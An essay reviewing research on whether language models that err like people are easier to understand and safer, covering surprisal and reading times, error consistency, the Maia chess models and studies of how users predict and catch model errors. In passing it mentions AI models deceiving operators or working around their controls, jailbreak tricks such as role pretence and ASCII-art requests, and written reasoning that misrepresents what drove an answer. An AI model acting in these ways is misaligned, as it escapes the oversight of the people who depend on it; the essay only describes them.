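# Human-likeness as a criterion for judging the safety and interpretability of language models

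## What does it mean to call a language model human-like?

A language model is human-like to the degree that it resembles people. It can resemble them in the text it produces, in how it represents words and ideas internally, or in the steps it takes from a question to an answer. Psychologists study this resemblance to learn about people. Some researchers value it because they think a model that behaves as people do, and especially one that fails in the same ways, is easier to understand and safer to rely on. Whether they are right depends on which resemblance they mean and on what counts as understanding and safety.

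### How a language model works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. After "she poured the tea into the", it should give "cup" a much higher probability than "piano". (The real units are tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) N-gram models, an older kind, count how often a word follows the few words before it in a large collection of text. A large language model makes the same kind of prediction with a neural network, which uses billions of numerical weights to compute a probability for every possible next token from the preceding text.

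Developers set most of those weights in pre-training. They run the network over text, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, put the training text of Meta's Llama 3 at up to 15 trillion words, compared with at most 100 million words for a typical English-speaking child by the age of 12. The finished model writes by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

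Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers and on instructions paired with good responses. People or another model then rate its answers, and further training favours the kind that are rated higher. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, complain that companies disclose little about these steps. This matters for any claim of human-likeness because an outsider who finds a resemblance often cannot tell whether it came from the pre-training text or from post-training.

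Nobody writes down the rules a language model will follow. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand". Ku and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from cognitive scientists, who have spent some 70 years studying the human mind, which nobody designed either.

### What a cognitive model is for

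A cognitive model is a computational system meant to explain or predict how people perceive, read, reason or choose. The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences describes the traditional kind as a working program that performs a task and whose behaviour serves as a set of predictions to compare with human data. Matching people's errors matters as much in that comparison as matching their successes. A pocket calculator gets every sum right but is worthless as a theory of mental arithmetic, while a program that slows down on the sums people find hard and fails to carry where people forget to might be a good one.

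Psychologists began using language models to study human cognition because the models can do many of the tasks psychologists set, without anyone having to build each ability by hand. Psychologists also use them as stand-ins for survey respondents or other characters, and *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) distinguishes the two uses. A model that convincingly plays a nervous job applicant may still process a sentence quite differently from any human applicant.

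Researchers disagree about how much a cognitive model must do beyond predicting behaviour. In January 2025, Shah and Varma argued that prediction matters more than explanation. In their view, if a model's pattern of performance matches the human pattern, researchers may use it to predict what people will do, and success on many tasks gives some confidence about the next one. By August 2026, both had joined others in a stricter position. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that behavioural fit, meaning how well a model's outputs predict human responses, cannot by itself make the model an explanation of human thought. They want researchers to compare the model with rival models and simpler baselines, and to study its internal workings.

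Cognitive scientists use language models to learn about people, while those who offer human-likeness as a mark of safety use what we know about people to form expectations about a model. Evidence gathered for the first purpose does not automatically serve the second. The word "alignment" adds to the confusion. In the cognitive literature it means a match between model outputs and human behaviour, but in AI safety, as Shah and colleagues note, it means bringing a system's goals or conduct into line with human values or intentions. A model could be well aligned in one sense and poorly aligned in the other.

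### Surprisal and reading time

The most common bridge between a language model and a human reader is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits because 4 is 2², and a word with probability 1/64 carries 6 bits because 64 is 2⁶. A word that was certain carries 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

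Because surprisal is logarithmic, it depends on the ratio between probabilities. A fall in probability from 1 to 0.5 adds one bit, and so does a fall from 0.1 to 0.05, although the second drop is a tenth the size. The review *Prediction in reading* uses these same numbers to distinguish two theories of reading. Differences among very unlikely words matter a good deal to a reader if effort follows surprisal, but would hardly matter if it followed raw probability.

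One way to test whether a language model is human-like is to check whether the words that surprise it are also the words that slow people down when they read. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" to mean an elderly man and expect a verb next, but find another "the". They have to go back and read "the old" as old people and "man" as a verb meaning to crew. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, one whose opening invites a wrong reading that must later be revised. Psychologists can measure the delay at each word. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word and a computer records the time between presses; in eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers can then compare these times with how unexpected the model finds each word, which is calculated from the probability it assigns to that word.

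For decades, researchers estimated word probabilities by asking people to fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence. But as Oh and Linzen explain, people rarely produce unlikely words, so distinguishing the probabilities of two such words would take millions of participants.

In 2001, Hale proposed measuring reading difficulty by surprisal in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, and applied the measure to another famous garden path, "the horse raced past the barn fell". (The horse that somebody raced past the barn is the one that fell.) Hale wrote a grammar of fourteen rules, estimated the important probabilities from a sample of parsed text, and had a program track every analysis that fit the words so far. The surprisal at each word measures how much probability that word eliminates. No word up to "barn" has a surprisal above 1 bit. "Fell" has a surprisal of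 5.9 bits, a probability of about 1 in 60, because it rules out the reading in which the horse did the racing, and that reading had held nearly all the probability. Hale also tested "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", where the surprisal at "resigned" is 6.7 bits. Adding "who was" before "told" reveals the structure earlier and lowers the surprisal at "resigned" to 5.9 bits.

These numbers come from a toy grammar, and Hale was careful not to equate them with milliseconds. The general idea has held up. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) found in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* that reading time rises roughly in line with surprisal. However, the newest and most accurate language models predict reading times less accurately than some weaker ones.

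### Similar in what respect?

Surprisal concerns only a model's outputs. The textbook *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing* (2024), by the computational linguists Lisa Beinborn and Nora Hollenstein, sets out a wider scheme. According to Matusevych's review, the book judges a model's plausibility by how closely it resembles people along three dimensions.

A language model can be compared with people on three dimensions. The first is its decisions, including whether it gives the answers people give, finds the same items hard and fails on the same ones. The second is representational structure. A network stores each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, and researchers can check whether items that people judge similar are also close together in the network. The third is procedural strategy, the way the system works through its input. People read more or less in order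 and look longer at some words than at others, so a researcher might compare the weight a model gives to each word with how long readers look at it.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Towards Cognitively More Plausible Models*, Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) concede that they could not identify a single approach that improves all three at once. They recommend treating plausibility as a matter of degree, comparing models on one clearly defined aspect at a time, and paying more attention to how performance degrades under poor conditions than to how good it gets under ideal ones. On the project page *Cognitive Plausibility in NLP*, they also observe that disciplines look for different things: computer scientists tend to want benchmark scores indistinguishable from a person's, neuroscientists want learning that resembles changes in real synapses, and psychologists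 want realistic limits on memory, attention and the amount of training text.

Even within one dimension, how human-like a model appears depends on how it is measured. Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one way of mapping model outputs to human data may weaken or disappear under another. A claim such as "this model is 80% human-like" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the task and the measure.

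### Marr's levels

A second scheme, published in 1982 by the neuroscientist David Marr, describes any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to solve it. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those procedures. Marr used a cash register as one example. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the total does not depend on the order in which the shopper unloads the basket. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary. Its implementation might be gears or a chip. Two registers can therefore always show the same total while using entirely different algorithms and hardware.

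Nobody expects a language model to match a brain at the implementational level, and Beinborn and Hollenstein leave biology aside. The representations and procedures they discuss belong to Marr's algorithmic level. Behaviour underdetermines what happens at that level, as Hale's program shows. The program never backtracks, because it keeps every analysis that still fits the words. Rival theories hold that readers commit to one analysis and have to rebuild it when it fails. Both accounts predict a slowdown at "fell", so the slowdown alone cannot decide between them. Slaats and Martin (2025) make the related complaint in *What's surprising about surprisal* that relying on surprisal alone can get in the way of theories about mechanism.

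People and language models both use language, but it is doubtful that they use it to solve the same problem. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a long-running disagreement over whether human language exists to structure thought or to communicate. A pre-trained model is trained to predict the next token, and this difference can affect its behavior in unexpected ways. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. They attribute the gap to "30" appearing more often in ordinary text. People miscount too, but someone who can count 30 letters can normally count 29.

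### What "interpretable" and "safe" can mean

People call a system interpretable for at least three reasons, and they often shift between them without saying so. They may be able to predict what it does. An editor who has used a model for months, for example, may know which requests it will botch without knowing why. They may also be able to explain a particular output with reasons that make sense to them, though those reasons can be wrong. The model's own account can be wrong too, since Shah and colleagues report that written-out reasoning can misrepresent what drove the answer. Or researchers may know the internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability pursues this by studying what a network's parts do and, where possible, changing them to see what happens to the output. This is difficult because an accurate description of a network can be nearly useless. *The Cognitive Revolution in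 Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation, one can describe a trained network's representations only as lists of numbers and its algorithm only as the whole calculation from input to output.

"Safe" covers both reliability in use and freedom from dangerous conduct. A model is reliable if it does the job it is given without serious mistakes, such as leaving a drug allergy out of a patient summary. It is free of dangerous conduct if it does not deceive its operators, work around the controls on it, or help someone build a weapon. A reliable model can still behave dangerously, for example by carrying out a fraudster's instructions without error.

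### Three claims and a test

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that human-likeness is a good sign breaks into three separate claims.

The claim about understanding is that people can better predict and explain a model's behaviour when it resembles their own. This requires only that the outputs be similar, and experiments with human users can settle it. The claim about internals is that a model that behaves like a person probably works like one, so psychology is a guide to its representations and procedures. This infers internal workings from behaviour, which looks risky given Marr's levels. The claim about reliability and safety is that a more human-like model makes fewer serious mistakes or is less likely to do something dangerous. This could be false even if the other two claims were true, because a system can still fail in ways that people understand.

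Human-likeness is useful as a safety criterion only if a higher score predicts fewer bad failures on new cases, beyond what existing tests already reveal. The reading research suggests a way to check this. Shain and colleagues went beyond showing that surprisal correlates with reading time. They fitted statistical models to one part of their data and tested them on a part they had held back. Their baseline included word length and word frequency, among other things, but no measure of predictability. Adding surprisal improved the predictions on the held-back data.

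An equivalent study for safety would start with the results of many language models on existing accuracy and safety tests. An analyst would use those results to predict each model's serious failures on new tasks, then predict them again with a human-likeness score added. The score is useful if it improves predictions for models and tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction method, and if higher scores go with fewer or milder failures.

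Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. One misses ten that most people also miss, and the other misses ten that any adult would get right. If the first, more human-like model does less damage in later use, and the same holds across many such pairs, then human-likeness helps predict safety beyond what accuracy predicts. If accuracy weren't held fixed, human-likeness could seem to predict safety only because more capable models score higher on it and also fail less.

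## Are models that make human-like mistakes easier for people to understand?

Most people have a working theory of how other people go wrong. They expect a tired bookkeeper to swap digits, and they expect someone who struggles with long division to struggle with fractions too. The case for preferring language models with human-like mistakes rests on that theory. In premises, it runs:

1. People know roughly where other people make mistakes and what those mistakes look like.
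2. A model that makes mistakes in the same places fits what they know.
3. People can therefore foresee the model's errors, explain them and catch them.

Catching an error is a separate skill from predicting or explaining it. A hospital manager may predict that a nurse will make a mistake late in a double shift and still fail to catch it before it reaches a patient.

### Who makes the argument

According to Matusevych, Beinborn and Hollenstein's textbook starts from the idea that people find the behaviour of cognitively plausible models more intuitive to interpret. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because an intuitive interpretation can still be wrong.

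In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for the board and pieces, but usually set up invalid positions on it. Mineault and colleagues argue that a novice programmer might struggle with the code but would at least check that the app worked. They want to train models on records of human thought, such as eye movements and people thinking aloud, and expect the resulting systems to "fail better, in ways we can understand, anticipate, and correct". This is a forecast, since most of the data they would need does not yet exist.

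Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, begin with the safeguards people have built against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments. These safeguards work because human errors follow familiar patterns. Errors come at the edge of what someone knows, and they cluster, so a person who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. Fatigue makes errors worse, and people who are out of their depth often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that the errors of large language models don't follow these patterns. They come at seemingly random times and on any topic, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as confident either way.

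They propose two lines of research. One is to engineer models that make more human-like mistakes, for instance by extending the training on human ratings to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily. The other is to build new safeguards for the mistakes models actually make. For example, a checker can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which would try a person's patience, and combine the answers.

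Schneier and Sanders also concede that some of the models' odd behavior resembles people's. Rewording a question changes a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, have long been used to fool people. Others wouldn't work on a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in ASCII art.

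### Do the errors of 2026 models still look random?

Schneier and Sanders were describing the models of January 2025, and their claim that errors do not cluster no longer holds, at least in that form. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires correct answers to all four variants four times each, they averaged 85.8%.

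These two figures allow a rough check of whether errors occur independently. If they did, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16), and a model that is right 98% of the time would do so about 72% of the time. The top five models actually scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Since 58% of the prompts include an image, the clustering is real but weaker than the 73% suggests.

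Errors on text tasks also cluster. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models scored close to the maximum, and their few errors were mainly on questions that required Bayesian probability or concerned science that was still changing. A genetics teacher would probably expect students to make mistakes on these questions too.

Many of the visual clusters, though, are in tasks that people would not think to check. People who tried the visual prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* typically needed about a minute for each. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Kelly and colleagues' exam shows that models can still fail tasks that are easy for people, but it cannot show how often an ordinary user will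 meet such failures, because they deliberately selected prompts that some model had failed.

Some inconsistency also remains. *Beyond accuracy* compared twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models followed a word-count instruction across small variations in the request. GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy but 88% when it had to succeed on every variation, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%.

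Recent evidence gives more support to the complaint that models don't admit ignorance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2024 measurements in which models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments and rated how hard each prediction was. Human experts also rated the difficulty, and their ratings tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

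Even when a model hedges, readers may misunderstand the hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to words such as "unlikely" than people do. A patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will therefore tend to assume a smaller risk than the model estimated.

### Can people foresee the errors?

People expect AI to struggle with the problems that humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed this in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 beat the average person, with 82% correct against 67%, but its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. One group of participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and another group predicted how ChatGPT would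 do. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder, though predicted success fell half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32, against −0.65 for people). Participants also lowered their assessment of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

The first premise held, since participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with what people find hard. This expectation misled them because the second premise, that the model's mistakes resemble human ones, was false. Participants also gave human difficulty only half as much weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance as when predicting a person's. Even a model with perfectly human errors might therefore surprise its users until they learned that their ordinary expectations applied in full.

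The same habit appears outside mathematics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

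*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined the consequences of these expectations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict them from the text.

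The researchers then let BERT stand in for users and scored eight language models on how well their answers matched what users would believe. The score for one question, before a final step that puts all the results on a scale from 0 to 1, is

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the user's belief that the answer will be correct, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user who is 90% sure of a correct answer earns 0.9 if the answer is correct and 0.1α if it is wrong, whereas complete distrust of a wrong answer earns α. The user would rely on the model only when b reaches α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

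At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and the small model Alpaca had the worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 had the worst (0.379). GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its good answers led the simulated users to trust it on questions it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Hardly any human mathematician has that gap, so a user who has seen the model succeed will assume the model doesn't have it either. If the user asks ten questions of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong. A weaker model that can do only arithmetic will make no mistakes if its user knows to ask it nothing else.

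This supports the argument from familiar errors well, because users would find it hard to foresee a gap that no person has. However, the measured effect is much weaker than the illustration. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, and the beliefs came from BERT, not from people deciding whether to rely on a model. The study also did not include a model built to have human-like gaps.

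### Do failures fall on the tasks people find hard?

If people judge a model by how hard humans find a task, they need to know how well that difficulty predicts the model's failures. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They asked people how likely the average person was to fail at various questions, and used the replies to place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores about 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" about 50.

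In almost every case, the models' accuracy fell as questions became harder for humans. People who expect models to make more mistakes on harder questions are therefore right on average, but this expectation fails on easy questions, where users would most want to rely on it. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level on any of the five kinds of task, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The only clear case in which users could safely rely on a model was GPT-4 on easier science questions.

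The newer models also declined fewer questions. Early models often responded without giving an answer, while those with more post-training gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Models did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder, so users could not take an answer as a sign that the model could handle the question.

These models are now outdated, but later tests show much the same pattern. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed "data", "papa" and similar words more than 92% of the time in word puzzles where people found them easily.

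### Does foresight require human-likeness?

People rely on calculators without hesitation, even though a calculator is nothing like a person. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) use this example to separate two things a user might want from a tool: strengths that match what the user already expects, and a clear view of where those strengths end, which the user can also get from experience.

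In their experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, bids measure how willing people are to rely on a tool, not whether they can predict which diagrams it will get wrong.

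Analysts can also predict a model's errors without assuming that it resembles a person. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the demands of each question on 18 scales and build a profile of what a given model can handle. Comparing a question's demands with the model's profile predicts success on individual questions, including those from unfamiliar tests, better than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions. Ordinary users won't do this before asking a question, but a company deciding where to deploy a model could.

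### The Maia chess models

The clearest example of a program built to make human mistakes is Maia, a neural network that plays chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) worried that strong programs approach problems so differently from people that their advice could be uninterpretable or even dangerous to follow. They trained nine versions of Maia on games people played online, each using players from a different band of skill, from a rating of about 1100 to about 1900 on a site where the average is 1525.

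The usual way to give an amateur a fair game is to limit how many moves ahead a strong chess engine searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried this with 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, and found that it does not make the engine play like a person. Stronger versions predicted people's moves better than weaker ones did, even when the people were weak players. But each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those whose games it had trained on. Another network, trained on the same games, learned to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake.

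Later systems predict human play even better. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with one model and predicts people's mistakes more accurately. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), picks the move a person played 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia's resemblance to human players also seems to hold in unfamiliar positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with a stronger engine, which led Maia into positions it might not otherwise have reached, and it still showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for.

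Maia satisfies the second premise about as well as any model so far, though only in chess. But these scores measure how well Maia predicts people, while the argument depends on how well people predict Maia. Researchers could test this directly by showing club players a set of positions and asking where Maia will go wrong, then asking the same about a version of Stockfish weakened to equal strength. If the players predicted Maia's mistakes no better than Stockfish's, the human-likeness of Maia's mistakes would not be helping them.

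Monroe and colleagues also treat predicting human moves and making a network interpretable as separate goals. Their design handles each square of the board as a separate unit, so researchers can trace parts of the computation to particular squares. The same design improved Leela, an engine that already played far better than any human. The interpretability gain came from how the network represents the board and did not depend on human-like play.

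### Can people explain the errors, or do they only feel that they can?

People overrate how well they understand one another. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked participants how well they understood the way a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses a video interview, or a radiologist reads a scan. Other participants answered the same question about an algorithm doing the job. Half of each group had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

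| Who or what decides | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants at first clearly felt that they understood people's decisions better than an algorithm's, but most of that difference disappeared once they had to explain how the decision was made. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the initial difference to projection, in which people assume that others decide as they themselves would. In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist fell by 0.36 points after they tried to explain the decision, compared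 with 1.06 points without the writing exercise. The same exercise made no significant difference to the drop in ratings for the algorithm.

This gives critics of human-likeness a serious objection. If people project more onto things that seem similar to them, they will project more onto a model that errs like a person. They would feel that they understood its mistakes, but might be wrong about the cause every time. For example, a person who misreads a drug name may have been tired, but tiredness can't explain the same mistake in a language model. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test a human-like algorithm, so the objection extends their result by analogy, though the mechanism they found gives it some support.

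A defender can reply that the fault lies in how companies present these systems. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) observes that developers deliberately design AI to mimic human behaviour, and a company could keep the human-like errors while dropping the human name and manner. Dreyfuss and Raux found evidence that presentation matters in another experiment, in which participants spent 60 rounds assigning mathematics problems either to people or to an AI. People did better than the AI on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and worse on the hard ones (23% against 66%). Some participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, while others saw a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group handed every problem to the AI, including those that people did better, compared with 15% of the black-box group.

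The reply works for that experiment, since the AI's success rates were the same under both descriptions. It works less well for another study by the same researchers, which kept the presentation fixed and varied the errors. Parents saw real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood a question. Some saw reasonable misunderstandings, such as (to invent an example) answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw unreasonable ones, which would be like answering the same question with a comparison of baby food brands. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, yet the unreasonable ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable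 ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux think the second group was too harsh, because Dewey is right most of the time. With a worse chatbot, the same habit would keep people using it when they should stop, because its errors would look reasonable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found similar leniency when participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. They rated the AI about 30 points lower when it missed someone, even if the person was barely visible, and about 12 points lower still if the person was easy to see. This effect comes from the errors, so changing the presentation would not remove it.

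### Can people catch the errors?

Expecting a model to make errors does not reliably help people spot them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' answers and asked whether each was correct. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers on those questions, and they often accepted wrong ones. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. For an anagram, a person can check that the proposed word uses the right letters even if the model found it in a strange way.

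Human-like errors may be harder to notice than other errors. A checker will immediately notice a claim that cabbages eat goats, but may miss a plausible mistake in a dosage because it looks like something a competent person would write, and the checker may share the misunderstanding behind it. Familiarity with a type of error helps a checker decide where to look, but does not help them recognise the error when they read it.

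Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on both problems together, so that errors fall where people expect them and wrong answers are less likely to get past a human checker. This is close to the first line of research that Schneier and Sanders propose, but it usefully also considers whether people catch the errors. Such training would need a lot of data on what people find hard, and models are not yet a good substitute for it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that making models larger did not reliably improve their estimates of what students find difficult, but did make the models agree more with one another.

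*Humanity's First Exam* gives some support to the other line of research, building safeguards around the errors models actually make. The five best models got at least one answer right in every family of prompts, but they often failed to get all 16 right. Asking again would therefore expose many of their errors, because the answers would disagree. It would not expose an error that a model repeats every time. Asking a different model would not always help either, because models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest medical genetics questions.

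## Do language models make the mistakes people make?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia to make the mistakes human chess players make. Developers rarely build language models that way. They train the models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, so any resemblance to human error is a by-product. A model can resemble people in which words it predicts poorly, which questions it gets wrong, or what its wrong answers look like. Over the past few years, models have become less like people on some of these measures and more like them on others.

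### How researchers measure the resemblance

Reading times depend on much besides predictability. To isolate it, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times, much as Shain and colleagues did. The baseline regression uses such things as a word's length and its position in the sentence, and the full regression adds surprisal. The score is the difference between them:

ΔLL = log-likelihood of the full regression − log-likelihood of the baseline regression

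The log-likelihood is higher when the regression gives more probability to the times people took. If one model's surprisal raises it more than another's, with the same readers and the same baseline, its surprisal better predicts where people slow down. In *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), the baseline also includes the length, frequency and reading time of the previous word, because a hard word can slow the reader on the next one too.

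This score depends on the pattern of surprisals across words, not their overall size, because the regression estimates how many milliseconds to allow for each bit. If one model's surprisals were all exactly half of another's, the two models would score the same.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, researchers can use error consistency, a measure from work on image recognition. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2020 study that shares its main title with the medical study mentioned earlier, applied it to people and neural networks classifying the same 160 images. The difficulty is that two accurate systems agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance.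 Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that figure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 84% of the questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Out of 100 questions, they both miss 12, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means they tend to miss different questions.

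Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one is an understandable slip and the other is nonsense. A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If people get 80% right and a model gets 95% right, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if people miss every question the model misses. A very accurate model will therefore tend to look unlike people on this measure, whatever its few errors are like.

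### Better at predicting text, worse at predicting readers

Surprisal has predicted reading times well, and *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence for this from eleven languages. For years, better language models also predicted reading times better, but according to Oh and Linzen, this relationship reversed in studies published from around 2022.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicted human reading times. The models came from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) and had between 124 million and 66 billion weights. The reading times came from two datasets, one of 181 people reading ten stories at their own pace and the other of ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Within each family, larger models predicted the next word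 better but reading times worse, and the smallest model gave the best fit on both datasets.

The amount of training matters as well as size. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied both and found that most models of contemporary size fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used for Llama 3. Further training improved the models' predictions of text but worsened their fit to reading times. Oh and Linzen found the same rise and fall in fit when they repeated the analysis on many versions of one set of models. This explains why the earlier studies found the opposite, since their models were small enough, or had seen little enough text, that their fit was still improving.

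### Do the models remember too much?

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to models' memory of their training text and of the passage they are processing. Someone reading the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" may never have known where Presley was born or may have forgotten. The fact probably appeared many times in a large model's training text, so the model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, even though many people would slow down at that word.

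Oh and Schuler (2022) found this pattern when they looked at which words' reading times the regressions predicted poorly. In both datasets and all three model families, people took longer over proper names than surprisal predicted, and the gap grew with model size. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. The largest models' surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models', so the largest models gave the words more than four times the probability that the smallest did.

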